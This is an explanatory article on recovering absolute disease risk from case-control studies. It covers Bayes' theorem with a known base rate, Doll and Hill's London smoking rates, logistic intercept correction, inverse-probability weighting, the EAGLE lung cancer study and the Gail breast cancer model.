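# Recovering absolute risk from case-control data using external incidence rates

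## Why does a case-control study give relative odds but not absolute risk?

A case-control study selects people by whether they have an outcome, usually a disease. People with the disease are the cases, and people without it are the controls. The investigator finds out what share of each group had an earlier exposure, such as smoking or taking a particular drug, and uses the two shares to calculate how strongly the exposure is associated with the disease. These data alone do not give the absolute risk, which is the probability that a person with given characteristics will develop the disease within a stated period, such as five years. Patients and doctors usually want to know the absolute risk, so epidemiologists combine the study data with outside information, often incidence rates published by cancer registries. The same problem arises with any data selected by outcome, including test sets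 that engineers have filled with rare failures of AI systems.

Breslow, in *Case-Control Studies*, traces the case-control design back at least to 1843, when a researcher named Guy compared the occupations of men with consumption to those of men with other diseases. It became famous, and controversial, in 1950, when three groups used it to link cigarettes to lung cancer. Its main attraction is that it can find a link with few subjects. In 1971 Herbst and colleagues used only eight cases and 32 controls to link an outbreak of vaginal adenocarcinoma, a rare cancer, in young women to the drug diethylstilbestrol. The mothers of seven of the cases had taken the drug during the pregnancy, while none of the control mothers had any history of oestrogen use in pregnancy.

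The alternative is a cohort study, which follows healthy people to see who develops the disease. If the disease is rare, the study must follow a very large number of people for a long time. According to *Fundamental Measures of Disease Occurrence and Association*, a textbook chapter from the World Health Organization's cancer research agency (IARC), stable rates for most individual cancers require a population of one million or more. In *What Do Case-Control Studies Estimate?*, Knol, Vandenbroucke and colleagues (2008) call the case-control design indispensable when the disease is rare or the exposure is expensive to measure.

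Case-control sampling is efficient, but it cannot by itself give absolute risk, as the 1971 data show. All seven exposed daughters in that sample had cancer, but this does not mean that an exposed daughter's risk was 100%, because the investigators chose the cases because they had cancer.

### Risk, rate and odds

The basic measures are easiest to see in a cohort, because its members are not selected by outcome. Pearce (2026), in *Collapsibility in case-control studies*, describes a hypothetical cohort of 20,000 exposed and 20,000 unexposed people, followed for up to ten years. During that time, 6,000 of the exposed and 3,000 of the unexposed fall ill. Pearce assumes that the cases occur on average halfway through, so cases contribute five years of observation each and everyone else contributes ten.

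| Measure | How to calculate it | Exposed | Unexposed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | cases ÷ people at the start | 30% | 15% | 2.00 |
| Rate | cases ÷ person-years at risk | 3.5 per 100 | 1.6 per 100 | 2.18 |
| Odds | cases ÷ people who stayed well | 0.43 | 0.18 | 2.43 |

A risk is a probability and needs a period to go with it. A rate counts new cases per unit of time among people who are still free of the disease, and its value at a single instant is the hazard. If the rate is constant and nothing else removes people from observation, then

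risk = 1 − exp(−rate × time).

IARC gives the example of a rate of 0.02 a year over three years. The cumulative rate is 0.06, but the risk is slightly lower, at 5.8%, because people who have already fallen ill can no longer become new cases. A risk P can also be expressed as odds of P/(1 − P). The risk and the odds differ substantially when the risk is 30% (0.30 and 0.43) but are almost equal when it is 1% (0.0100 and 0.0101).

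The last column of the table gives the comparative measures. The odds ratio is the odds of the outcome with the exposure divided by the odds without it. The relative risk is the risk or the rate with the exposure divided by the risk or the rate without it, so the term covers both the 2.00 and the 2.18. King and Zeng (2002), in *Estimating risk and rate levels, ratios and differences in case-control studies*, dropped the term "relative risk" because other writers had applied it to all three ratios.

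### Two towns with the same study

The base rate, π, is the share of the population in which the outcome occurs. Suppose two hypothetical towns of 100,000 people each differ only in π, which is 0.1% in the low-risk town and 5% in the high-risk town. In both towns, half of the people who get the disease were exposed, as were a fifth of the people who do not get it.

| | Low-risk town | High-risk town |
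|---|---|---|
| Exposed cases | 50 | 2,500 |
| Unexposed cases | 50 | 2,500 |
| Exposed non-cases | 19,980 | 19,000 |
| Unexposed non-cases | 79,920 | 76,000 |
| Risk if exposed | 0.25% | 11.6% |
| Risk if unexposed | 0.06% | 3.2% |

An investigator runs the same study in each town, drawing 100 cases and 100 controls at random. In both the low-risk and the high-risk town, the expected result is 50 exposed and 50 unexposed cases, and 20 exposed and 80 unexposed controls. The odds ratio is therefore (50 × 80) ÷ (50 × 20) = 4 in each.

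The two tables are identical, so their four numbers don't show that the investigators sampled at very different rates. The investigator in the low-risk town took every case and about one non-case in 1,000, while the investigator in the high-risk town took one case in 50 and one non-case in 950.

The proportion of exposed participants who are cases does not estimate the risk among the exposed, because it depends on how many controls the investigator can afford to recruit. Seventy of the 200 participants were exposed, and 50 of those 70 were cases. That is 71%, which is wrong for both towns. With 400 controls instead of 100, the expected number of exposed controls rises from 20 to 80, and the proportion falls to 50 out of 130, or 38%. The odds ratio is still (50 × 320) ÷ (50 × 80) = 4.

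In the low-risk town, 10,000 exposed people will have about 19 more cases than 10,000 unexposed people; in the high-risk town, they will have about 844 more. With real risk factors, the same relative risk also gives different absolute risks when the underlying rate changes with age. Pfeiffer (2024), in *Absolute Risk*, describes a woman with two sisters who had breast cancer, no children, and a first period at age 12. Her relative risk is 5.39 compared with a woman at the lowest level of every risk factor. That means her chance of breast cancer in the next five years is 1.1% at age 35 and 6.7% at age 75.

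### Why the odds ratio survives and π does not

Early critics of the case-control design argued that disease rates were what mattered and that comparing exposure histories gave no information about them. According to Breslow, the statistician Jerome Cornfield corrected them in 1951 with a short argument from Bayes' theorem, the rule for converting the probability of an exposure given a disease into the probability of the disease given the exposure.

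Write p₁ for the share of cases who were exposed and p₀ for the share of non-cases who were exposed. Random samples of cases and controls estimate both. By Bayes' theorem, among exposed people,

Pr(case, given exposed) = p₁π ÷ Pr(exposed)

Pr(non-case, given exposed) = p₀(1 − π) ÷ Pr(exposed).

Dividing the upper line by the lower one gives the odds of disease among the exposed, and Pr(exposed) cancels:

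odds if exposed = (p₁/p₀) × π/(1 − π).

The same steps for unexposed people give

odds if unexposed = (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀) × π/(1 − π).

Both odds contain the factor π/(1 − π), so it disappears from their ratio:

odds ratio = p₁(1 − p₀) ÷ p₀(1 − p₁).

The right-hand side is also the odds of exposure among cases, p₁/(1 − p₁), divided by the odds of exposure among non-cases, p₀/(1 − p₀). The exposure odds ratio therefore equals the disease odds ratio, so the investigator can calculate the ratio of interest from the case-control data.

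In both towns, the study yields a multiplier of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for exposed people and 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for unexposed people. These multiply the overall odds of disease, which are 1 to 999 in the low-risk town and 1 to 19 in the high-risk town. An investigator who has only the study knows both multipliers but not the overall odds.

The proof requires that exposed and unexposed cases had the same chance of entering the study, and that exposed and unexposed controls did too. In an IARC example, the true odds ratio is 2.03 and the study takes all the cases and 10% of the non-cases. If the investigator samples only 5% of the unexposed non-cases but still 10% of the exposed ones, the calculated odds ratio drops to 1.02 and the association almost disappears. Hospital controls are a common source of this bias, because the exposure may have contributed to their admission.

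No analysis of the same sample can recover π. Once the investigator has fixed the numbers of cases and controls, only the number exposed in each group is left to chance. The number of exposed cases depends on p₁, and the number of exposed controls depends on p₀. The probability of any particular table is the product of the probabilities of these two counts, and neither involves π. Towns with the same p₁ and p₀ are therefore equally likely to produce any given table, whatever their base rates, so no statistical method can tell from the table which town it came from.

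A larger sample does not reveal the absolute risk either, because the investigator set the ratio of cases to controls. It does make the odds ratio more precise. With 100 cases and 100 controls, the 95% confidence interval around the estimate of 4 runs from about 2.1 to 7.5. With 10,000 of each, it narrows to between 3.8 and 4.3. The risk among exposed people, p₁π ÷ [p₁π + p₀(1 − π)], can still be anything between 0 and 1, because π can.

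The missing information therefore has to come from outside the study. Keogh and Cox (2014), in *A general formulation*, state that this requires additional information on the proportions of cases and controls in the underlying population. King and Zeng point out that the exposed share of the whole population would also work in principle, but in practice it is a poor way to estimate a small π. In the low-risk town, that share is 20.03%, compared with 20% among the non-cases alone, and a survey would have to be extremely precise to detect the difference. An analyst who knows π and has fitted a logistic regression (the standard model, in which each risk factor multiplies the odds) only needs to correct its constant term. If π is unknown, the data can at best put bounds on some of the quantities of interest.

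### When the odds ratio is close to the relative risk

Most readers of a study take an odds ratio of 4 to mean "four times as likely". How wrong that is depends on the risks themselves. Write P₁ for the risk among exposed people and P₀ for the risk among unexposed people. Then

odds ratio = (P₁/P₀) × (1 − P₀)/(1 − P₁).

When both risks are small, the last factor is close to 1 and the odds ratio is close to the relative risk. In the low-risk town the relative risk is 3.99, almost the same as the odds ratio of 4. In the high-risk town it is 3.65, so the odds ratio overstates it by about a tenth. For a protective exposure the odds ratio is lower than the relative risk, so in both directions it makes the association look stronger than the relative risk does.

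"Rare" here refers to the risk over the study period, which must be low in the exposed group too. A disease can be uncommon in a town but still affect a large share of the few people with a powerful exposure. There is no agreed cut-off. Knol and colleagues cite an analysis in which the bias becomes substantial once more than about 10% of people fall ill during the study, and they mention other authors who use 5% or 20%. In Pearce's cohort, 22.5% of people fall ill, and the odds ratio of 2.43 substantially overstates the risk ratio of 2.00.

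A larger sample does not help either. Kerr, Greenland and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and reporting odds ratios as rate-ratio estimates in case-control studies*, stress that odds and risk are different population quantities, so the difference between them persists at any sample size. When a disease is rare, the odds ratio approximates the relative risk well, but knowing that the disease is rare is not enough to determine π. The base rate could be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, and the absolute risks in those two cases differ roughly a hundredfold.

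Many modern studies avoid the approximation by choosing controls as each case occurs, from everyone still at risk at that moment. This yields the ratio of the two rates, even for a common disease, whereas choosing controls at the end of follow-up, from people who stayed well throughout, yields the odds ratio discussed so far. Kerr and colleagues note that interpreting the result as a rate ratio requires the ratio of the hazards to stay constant over time and the analysis to compare each case with the controls chosen at the same moment.

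Knol and colleagues examined 150 published studies, 125 of which recruited new cases. Only 16 of those 125 needed the disease to be rare for their odds ratio to approximate a relative risk. However, neither scheme gives the rates themselves. Controls chosen for each case indicate how exposure is distributed among the people at risk, but King and Zeng show that calculating a rate also requires the number of people at risk when each case occurred.

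## How do sampling fractions or an overall incidence restore the missing probability?

In his 1951 paper on cancers of the lung, breast and cervix, Cornfield showed that the exposure odds ratio equals the disease odds ratio. According to Breslow, he also pointed out there that an investigator who knows the overall risk of the disease from another source can combine it with the study's relative risk to get separate absolute risks for exposed and unexposed people.

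The reasoning is that the overall risk is an average of the risks in the two groups, weighted by their sizes. Suppose a share e of the population is exposed, the exposure multiplies the risk by r, and unexposed people have a risk of R₀. Then

π = (1 − e)R₀ + e × r × R₀, so R₀ = π ÷ (1 − e + er).

The controls provide an estimate of e, and the odds ratio approximates r if the disease is rare. In the two hypothetical towns, e is about 0.2 and the odds ratio is 4, so the divisor is 1.6. In the low-risk town, where π is 0.1%, this gives the true risks of 0.06% for unexposed people and 0.25% for exposed people. In the high-risk town, where π is 5%, it gives 3.1% and 12.5%, but the true risks are 3.2% and 11.6%. The error comes from treating a disease that affects one person in 20 as rare.

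### Bayes' theorem with a known base rate

Bayes' theorem gives the exact answer, with no assumption that the disease is rare. King and Zeng write it, for a single exposure, as

risk if exposed = p₁π ÷ [p₁π + p₀(1 − π)],

where p₁ and p₀ are again the exposed shares of cases and of non-cases. The numerator is the share of the whole population who are both exposed and ill, and the denominator is the share who are exposed. In the low-risk town this is 0.0005 ÷ (0.0005 + 0.1998), or 0.25%. In the high-risk town it is 0.025 ÷ (0.025 + 0.19), or 11.6%. For unexposed people, the analyst replaces p₁ and p₀ with 1 − p₁ and 1 − p₀ and gets 0.06% and 3.2%. All four results match the true risks.

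These are the expected results, and a real sample of 100 cases and 100 controls would differ from them by chance, even if π were known exactly. The 95% confidence interval for an exposed person's risk would run from about 0.16% to 0.39% in the low-risk town and from about 8% to 17% in the high-risk town.

The answer also depends on what π measures. Cornfield used prevalence, the share of people who are ill at a given moment, and in a later symposium paper still said that retrospective studies, "as usually done", give only relative prevalence. Breslow considers incidence, the share who newly fall ill during a period, a better measure for studying causes. An exposure that helps patients survive longer will be more common among people who are currently ill, even if it doesn't affect who gets the disease.

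### Doll and Hill's death rates for London smokers

In *Study of the Aetiology of Carcinoma of the Lung* (1952), published the year after Cornfield's paper, Doll and Hill applied the same idea to rates. Breslow reconstructs their calculation for men aged 45 to 64 in Greater London. Government records showed that 937,000 such men lived there and that 1,474 of them died of lung cancer each year, an overall rate of 1.57 per 1,000. The study included 539 cases and 932 controls from the same area and age group.

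Doll and Hill divided the 937,000 men among six levels of smoking in the same proportions as the controls, and the 1,474 deaths in the same proportions as the cases. Two of the 539 cases and 38 of the 932 controls were non-smokers, which corresponds to 5.5 deaths a year among about 38,200 men, or 0.14 deaths per 1,000 men a year.

| Cigarettes a day | Cases | Controls | Lung cancer deaths per 1,000 men a year |
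|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 38 | 0.14 |
| 1–4 | 19 | 87 | 0.59 |
| 5–14 | 197 | 397 | 1.35 |
| 15–24 | 171 | 279 | 1.67 |
| 25–49 | 129 | 119 | 2.95 |
| 50 or more | 21 | 12 | 4.76 |

The calculation amounts to a simple formula:

rate at a given level = overall rate × (share of cases at that level ÷ share of controls at that level).

The calculation assumes that the controls smoked as much as other London men of their age, and that the cases smoked about as much as the men who died of lung cancer. If the controls smoked more than other men, the calculation would put too many men in the heavy-smoking groups and make their death rates look too low. The number of participants also limits the precision of the rates. The rate for non-smokers is based on two cases, and its rough 95% interval is 0.03 to 0.6 per 1,000. For men who smoked 25 to 49 cigarettes a day, the interval is 2.4 to 3.7 per 1,000.

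*Estimability and estimation in case-referent studies* (Miettinen, 1976) gives a method for estimating rates and risks from case-control data. It calls the view that such studies could provide neither, which many epidemiologists evidently still held, "overly superficial and restrictive". The method starts from the incidence at each age for exposed and unexposed people combined, and uses the exposure data for that age to split it into two rates. Adding up the rates across ages gives a long-term risk, again without assuming that the disease is rare. As a rough illustration with the London figures, a constant annual rate of 2.95 per 1,000 over 20 years gives a 5.7% risk of dying of lung cancer, compared with 0.3% at the non-smokers' rate, if no one dies of anything else first.

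### Correcting the intercept

Dividing people into groups becomes impractical when there are many risk factors, because most combinations will contain few participants or none. Analysts therefore usually fit a logistic regression. With one exposure, coded x = 1 for exposed people and x = 0 for unexposed people, the model is

ln(odds of disease) = β₀ + β₁x.

In both towns' samples, the slope β₁ is ln 4 = 1.386. The intercept β₀ is the log odds of being a case among unexposed participants, ln(50/80) = −0.470. The slope is correct for the population, but the intercept depends on the investigator's choice to recruit as many controls as cases.

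The size of the error follows from the sampling fractions. Let f₁ be the share of all cases who entered the study and f₀ the share of all non-cases. Among people with the same value of x, the study includes f₁ of the cases and f₀ of the non-cases, so

odds in the sample = odds in the population × f₁/f₀.

On the log scale, this multiplication adds ln(f₁/f₀) to the intercept and leaves the slope unchanged. To undo it, the analyst subtracts the same amount. King and Zeng give the correction in terms of the base rate. If ȳ is the share of participants who are cases, the corrected intercept is

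β₀ − ln[((1 − π)/π) × (ȳ/(1 − ȳ))].

Half of the participants in each town are cases, so ȳ/(1 − ȳ) is 1 and the correction depends only on π.

| | Low-risk town | High-risk town |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept in the sample | −0.470 | −0.470 |
| Amount to subtract | ln 999 = 6.907 | ln 19 = 2.944 |
| Corrected intercept | −7.377 | −3.414 |
| Risk if unexposed | 0.06% | 3.2% |
| Risk if exposed | 0.25% | 11.6% |

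To get the last two rows, the analyst adds 1.386 to the corrected intercept for exposed people and converts the log odds L into a risk with 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−L)). The results match those from Bayes' theorem.

The sampling fractions give the same correction. The ratio f₁/f₀ is 1 ÷ (100/99,900) = 999 in the low-risk town and (1/50) ÷ (1/950) = 19 in the high-risk town. The agreement is exact for any study. If n people out of a population of N take part, then f₁ = ȳn/(πN) and f₀ = (1 − ȳ)n/[(1 − π)N], so n and N cancel in the ratio f₁/f₀. An analyst therefore needs only π or f₁/f₀, and does not need the population size.

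Changing only the intercept works because the model describes the log odds. If an analyst instead models the risk itself as a sum of contributions from each exposure, sampling by outcome also distorts the slopes, and changing the intercept cannot correct them.

### Weighting each person by the inverse of the sampling fraction

A more general approach is to weight each participant by the inverse of their chance of entering the study, so someone who had a 1 in 950 chance counts as 950 people. Breslow traces this method to a 1952 paper on survey sampling by Horvitz and Thompson.

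In the low-risk town, each case has a weight of 1 and each control a weight of 999, so the 20 exposed controls represent 19,980 exposed non-cases, the true number. In the high-risk town, each case has a weight of 50 and each control a weight of 950, and the 50 exposed cases represent 2,500. The weighted counts reproduce the population table, and the analyst can calculate the risks directly from it.

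Breslow notes that the weighted data support any analysis possible with exposure data on the whole cohort, including models of absolute risk. However, the weights do not add information. Software that treats the weighted total as 100,000 real participants will report confidence intervals that are far too narrow, so analysts have to use variance formulas designed for surveys.

### When the two corrections disagree

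With a single binary exposure, weighting and intercept correction give identical results because the logistic model can fit the risks in both exposure groups exactly. The two methods can differ when the model has fewer coefficients than there are distinct risks and its functional form is wrong.

Suppose 60,000 non-smokers, 30,000 light smokers and 10,000 heavy smokers live in a third town. The risk of a disease is 1% for non-smokers and light smokers but 8% for heavy smokers, so 1,700 people fall ill. An investigator recruits all the cases and 1,700 random controls, codes the three smoking levels as 0, 1 and 2, and fits a logistic model in which each step up in level multiplies the odds of disease by the same factor. That model is wrong, because the first step has no effect and the second has a large one.

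| | True risk | Weighted model | Unweighted model, corrected intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Light smokers | 1.0% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Heavy smokers | 8.0% | 6.3% | 5.1% |
| Predicted cases in the town | 1,700 | 1,700 | 1,625 |

Neither model describes the town well. The weighted model is the logistic curve that best fits the town's population, and its predictions add up to the correct number of cases. The unweighted model is the curve that best fits a group in which half the people are ill. Even after the standard shift to its intercept, it is not the best curve for the town and predicts about 4% too few cases. Adding a separate coefficient for heavy smoking would remove the disagreement, so a clear difference between the two sets of estimates is a useful sign that the model needs more work.

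Weighting makes the estimated slope less precise when the model is right. Suppose the odds of a rare disease triple from non-smokers to light smokers and again from light to heavy smokers, 60% of the controls are non-smokers, 30% are light smokers and 10% are heavy smokers, and the study has equal numbers of cases and controls. Weighting then increases the variance of the slope by about 14%, so the investigator would need about 14% more participants to reach the same precision. This happens because the weighted estimate depends heavily on the few controls who are heavy smokers. Intercept correction is therefore better for an analyst who trusts the model, and weighting is safer for one who mainly needs the predicted number of cases to be correct.

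### When investigators choose controls as each case occurs

In studies of this kind, the people still at risk when a case occurs form a risk set, and the investigator draws a few controls from it. Analysts usually fit a Cox model, in which each person's hazard is their relative risk multiplied by a baseline hazard that everyone shares and that can change over time. King and Zeng report that about six people per sampled risk set can be enough to estimate the relative risks almost as precisely as with the full cohort. However, the baseline hazard cancels out of the comparisons within each risk set because it is the same for everyone in the set.

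Langholz and Borgan showed in 1997 how to recover it. In a full cohort, the estimated baseline hazard rises in small steps, one at each moment when someone falls ill. The size of each step is 1 divided by the sum of the relative risks of everyone at risk. If the investigator has data on only m of the n people in the risk set, the sum will be too small, so Langholz and Borgan multiply it by n/m:

step = 1 ÷ [(n/m) × sum of the relative risks in the sampled set].

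Suppose 10,000 women are at risk when one of them falls ill, and the investigator draws three controls. The relative risks of the four women are 4, 4, 1 and 1, which add up to 10. Multiplying this sum by 10,000/4 gives 25,000, so the cumulative baseline hazard rises by 1/25,000, or 0.00004. If 20 cases occur during follow-up and each adds the same amount, the cumulative baseline hazard reaches 0.0008. A woman with a relative risk of 4 then has a cumulative hazard of 0.0032 and a risk of 0.32%.

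Scaling up a sampled set works even though the set always includes the case, and cases tend to have high relative risks. A risk set of three people with relative risks of 1, 1 and 4 shows why. With data on all three, the step would be 1/6. Suppose the investigator instead samples the case and one control.

- The sample consists of the two low-risk people with probability 1/6. Their relative risks add up to 2, which scales up to 3, and the step is 1/3.
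- The sample includes the high-risk person with probability 5/6. The sum is 5, which scales up to 7.5, and the step is 2/15.

The average is (1/6 × 1/3) + (5/6 × 2/15) = 1/6, the same as with full data. High-risk people are over-represented among the cases, and this exactly offsets the variation in the estimates. The result holds for risk sets of any size if the relative risks are correct.

The last step, converting hazard to risk, can also introduce error. King and Zeng use 1 − exp(−cumulative hazard), which ignores deaths from other causes. The formula in Breslow's chapter multiplies the hazard at each moment by the probability that the person is still free of disease and under observation, and adds up the products. The two methods give similar answers over a few years in young people, but the difference grows in old age, when many people die of other causes before the disease can occur.

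### Why matched studies need a rate for each stratum

Investigators often match controls to cases so that the two groups have the same age or sex distribution. Matching makes the sampling fractions differ between strata, so a single overall incidence rate is not enough to recover the absolute risks.

Breslow describes a fictitious cohort in which exposed people have a disease rate of 5 per 1,000 person-years and unexposed people have a rate of 1, regardless of sex. Most of the men are exposed and most of the women are not, so the men have more cases. An investigator takes all the cases and recruits the same number of controls of each sex.

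| | Men, exposed | Men, unexposed | Women, exposed | Women, unexposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person-years | 90,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| Cases | 450 | 10 | 50 | 90 |
| Controls | 414 | 46 | 14 | 126 |

Within each sex, the odds ratio is 5, as it should be. If the investigator ignores the matching and pools the men and women, it falls to 2.

The same mistake distorts the absolute rates. The overall rate is 600 cases in 200,000 person-years, or 3 per 1,000. Doll and Hill's formula, applied to the pooled data, gives 3 × 500/428 = 3.5 for exposed people and 3 × 100/172 = 1.7 for unexposed people, but the true rates are 5 and 1. The estimates are wrong because the pooled controls are mostly men, and therefore mostly exposed, although only half of the cohort's person-years are exposed.

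Using the overall rate for each sex solves the problem. The rate for men is 4.6 per 1,000, and 4.6 × 450/414 gives exactly 5 for the exposed. The rate for women is 1.4, and 1.4 × 50/14 also gives 5. The same calculation gives a rate of 1 for unexposed people of either sex. Each male control has a weight of 217 person-years, and each female control has a weight of 714.

Matching also prevents the study from measuring the effect of the matching factor. The controls in this example include more men than women only because the cases do, so the analyst cannot compare men's and women's overall rates from the matched sample alone. The outside rates of 4.6 and 1.4 restore this comparison. With individual matching, in which each case has its own controls, the analyst needs similar information about the strata from which the controls came. Breslow credits Greenland with extending Doll and Hill's method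 to matched studies in 1987.

### Lung cancer in northern Italy

The EAGLE study of lung cancer in Lombardy combined matching with known sampling fractions. Kovalchik, De Matteis and colleagues used its data to estimate how many extra cancers smoking causes in men and in women (*A regression model for risk difference estimation in population-based case–control studies*, 2013). An earlier logistic analysis had suggested that smoking raised men's odds of lung cancer more than women's, but gave no absolute risks.

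Over 34 months between 2002 and 2005, the investigators identified 2,100 patients with lung cancer at 13 hospitals. They drew 2,120 controls at random from the region's census within 90 strata defined by residence, age and sex. They completed interviews with 1,943 cases and 2,116 controls. Each case had a weight of 1, and each control's weight was the population of its stratum divided by the number of controls from that stratum.

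Kovalchik and colleagues first illustrate the method with sex as the only stratum. The 1,617 male controls came from a population of 774,221, so each represents about 479 men, while each of the 499 female controls represents about 1,706 women. There were 1,537 male cases and 406 female cases. The risk over the study period, which they round to three years, is therefore 1,537 ÷ (1,537 + 774,221), or 2.0 per 1,000, for men and 0.5 per 1,000 for women. Without the weights, the estimated risk would be about one half for both sexes, because the sample contains almost as many cases as controls of each sex.

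The full analysis used a model that Kovalchik and colleagues call lexpit, which adds two parts together:

risk = β′x + expit(γ₀ + γ′z).

The function expit converts log odds into a probability. The variables in x, here sex, smoking and the interaction between them, each add a fixed amount to the risk. The variables in z, such as age, education and years since quitting, affect the odds as in an ordinary logistic model. Because part of the model describes the risk itself, the analysts could not just correct an intercept and had to use weighting. They started from a weighted method that Benichou and Wacholder proposed in 1994 in a comparison of three ways to estimate exposure-specific incidence from case-control data. They then added constraints to keep every estimated risk between 0 and 1.

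One pack-year means smoking a pack a day for a year. Every ten pack-years added 52.9 cases per 100,000 men over three years, with a 95% confidence interval of 31.9 to 73.8. In women, the increase was 13.6 per 100,000. The interval for the difference between the sexes runs from 8.6 to 70.1, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. At 30 pack-years, smoking would add about 159 cases per 100,000 men and 41 per 100,000 women.

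The result is much weaker for people who had never smoked, a group that included only 29 of the male cases. The estimated risk was 4.6 per 100,000 higher in women than in men, which Kovalchik and colleagues present as evidence that some other cause of lung cancer affects women more. But the interval runs from −1.8 to 11.0, so the data are also compatible with no difference or a slightly lower risk in women.

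The weights add uncertainty. In Milan, 251 controls represented 45,477 men aged 65 to 69, or about 181 men each, but just two controls represented all 57,734 women aged 40 to 44. If one of those two women smoked, the analysis would count almost 29,000 women as smokers. The investigators had good reason to recruit few young controls, since few young people get lung cancer, but the estimates for the whole population then depend on a few interviews.

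The absolute risks are probably also slightly too low. The analysts gave each interviewed case a weight of 1 and made no adjustment for the 157 patients without a complete interview. Even if the 13 hospitals saw every lung cancer in the area, the estimated number of cases would therefore be 7.5% too low. If these cases were missing at random, the odds ratios would not change, so an ordinary case-control analysis could ignore the problem.

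Kovalchik and colleagues acknowledge that accurate weights may be hard to get when controls come from hospitals, because the investigator may not know what population the patients represent. They also note that the method gives risks only for the period in which the investigators collected cases. The EAGLE data therefore give a three-year risk, and a longer forecast would need incidence rates for the ages the person has not yet reached.

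## How does a breast cancer model turn relative risks into one woman's five-year risk?

A woman who asks about breast cancer may need a longer forecast than the EAGLE study's three years, such as her chance of getting it in the next five years or before she is 70. The Gail model estimates this from her age and a few facts about her history. It is named after Mitchell Gail, a statistician at the US National Cancer Institute (NCI), who published it with Brinton and colleagues in *Projecting individualized probabilities of developing breast cancer for white females* (1989) to help doctors advise their patients.

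The calculation uses the relative risks for the woman's history, the incidence of breast cancer at each age, and the death rate from all other causes. The result is an average for women of the same age with the same history. A five-year risk of 2% means that about 20 in 1,000 such women will develop the disease in that time, but the model cannot identify which ones. The National Cancer Institute's *Accessible version of the Breast Cancer Risk Assessment Tool*, which explains the model's online version, notes that the estimates for women who develop breast cancer overlap with those for women who do not.

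### The relative risks

Gail and colleagues took their relative risks from the Breast Cancer Detection Demonstration Project, which the NCI ran with the American Cancer Society. The project offered annual screening to more than 280,000 women from 1973 to 1980, according to *Mammographic features and breast cancer risk*, a later analysis of its mammograms. Their case-control study compared 2,852 white women who had breast cancer with about 3,140 matched controls.

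The model uses a woman's age at her first period, her age when her first child was born, her number of breast biopsies, and her number of first-degree relatives (mother, sisters and daughters) with breast cancer. *Assessing risk of breast cancer in an ethnically South-East Asia population* (Gao, Machin and colleagues, 2012), which adapts the model for Singapore, lists the logistic regression coefficients. For age at first period and number of biopsies, these correspond to the following relative risks.

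| Risk factor | Lowest level | Next level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age at first period | 14 or over: 1 | 12 or 13: 1.10 | Under 12: 1.21 |
| Biopsies, for women under 50 | None: 1 | One: 1.70 | Two or more: 2.88 |
| Biopsies, for women of 50 or over | None: 1 | One: 1.27 | Two or more: 1.62 |

The National Cancer Institute's *Estimating Breast Cancer Risk* explains that women who have had a biopsy are at higher risk because of whatever prompted it, not because the biopsy causes cancer. Gail and colleagues found a weaker association in women aged 50 or over, so the model uses one set of relative risks before a woman's 50th birthday and another from then on.

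The other two factors interact, so they need a table of their own. The same list of coefficients gives these relative risks.

| Age at first live birth | No affected relatives | One | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 1 | 2.61 | 6.80 |
| 20–24 | 1.24 | 2.68 | 5.78 |
| 25–29, or no children | 1.55 | 2.76 | 4.91 |
| 30 or over | 1.93 | 2.83 | 4.17 |

The analyst multiplies a woman's number from this table by her numbers for first period and biopsies to get her overall relative risk. For example, a woman with two affected sisters and no children has a 4.91 from the table, and a first period at age 12 gives her 1.10, so her relative risk is 4.91 × 1.10, or about 5.4.

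The 12 numbers in the second table are calculated from three coefficients, one for age at first birth, one for affected relatives, and one for the interaction between them. The 6.80 in the top row, for women with two or more affected relatives, is therefore the square of the 2.61 for women with one, apart from rounding, and not a separate estimate. If a second affected relative does not multiply the risk by as much as the first, the 6.80 is wrong, just as the equal steps between smoking levels gave wrong risks in the third town.

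*Breast Cancer Risk Assessment* (Zhang, 2020) is the manual for a software version of the model. The software multiplies the relative risk by 1.82 if a biopsy showed atypical hyperplasia, an overgrowth of abnormal cells, and by 0.93 if it did not. When a woman does not know how many of her relatives had breast cancer, the software records zero. Missing answers therefore tend to make the estimate too low.

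The relative risks also depend on what the participants remembered. *Designs for Developing and Evaluating Models of Absolute Risk* (Gail, 2004) lists recall bias as a potential disadvantage of case-control data. If women with cancer report their relatives' illnesses more fully than the controls do, the estimated relative risk for family history will be too high.

### From the average rate to the baseline hazard

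To turn a relative risk of 5.39 into an absolute risk, the analyst needs the baseline hazard, the rate at which women at the lowest level of every risk factor develop breast cancer. Registries publish only the composite incidence rate for women of all risk levels together, because they record age, sex and race but not age at first period or number of biopsies.

The two rates differ by a factor that follows from simple averaging. Write h₁ for the baseline hazard at a given age and h₁* for the composite rate. Suppose that a share wⱼ of the women still free of breast cancer at that age have relative risk rⱼ. They develop the disease at the rate h₁rⱼ, so the average over all women is

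h₁* = h₁ × (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …) = h₁ × r̄,

where r̄ is the population's mean relative risk. The baseline hazard is therefore h₁*/r̄. Cornfield's calculation for the two towns used the same division, with 1 − e + er as the mean relative risk.

Gail and colleagues express the result through the attributable risk, AR, which is the share of the disease rate that would vanish if everyone had the baseline hazard:

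AR = (h₁* − h₁) ÷ h₁*.

It follows that 1 − AR = h₁/h₁* = 1/r̄, and

baseline hazard = composite rate × (1 − AR).

The calculation uses attributable risk only to measure how far the average woman's hazard is above the baseline, so the risk factors don't have to be causes, despite the word "attributable". For example, part of the attributable risk in the Gail model comes from biopsies, but eliminating biopsies would not prevent any of the cancers attributed to them.

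### Why the cases are enough to find the attributable risk

Calculating r̄ directly requires the distribution of risk factors among women in general. In 1985 Bruzzi, Green and colleagues gave a formula that uses their distribution among the cases instead. If qⱼ is the share of cases with relative risk rⱼ, then

1 − AR = q₁/r₁ + q₂/r₂ + …,

which is the average of 1/r over the cases.

To prove it, start with the share of cases who come from group j. This group contains a share wⱼ of all women and has a hazard of h₁rⱼ, so

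qⱼ = wⱼh₁rⱼ ÷ h₁* = wⱼrⱼ ÷ r̄.

Dividing both sides by rⱼ gives qⱼ/rⱼ = wⱼ/r̄. The shares wⱼ add up to 1, so the sum of qⱼ/rⱼ over all groups is 1/r̄, which is 1 − AR.

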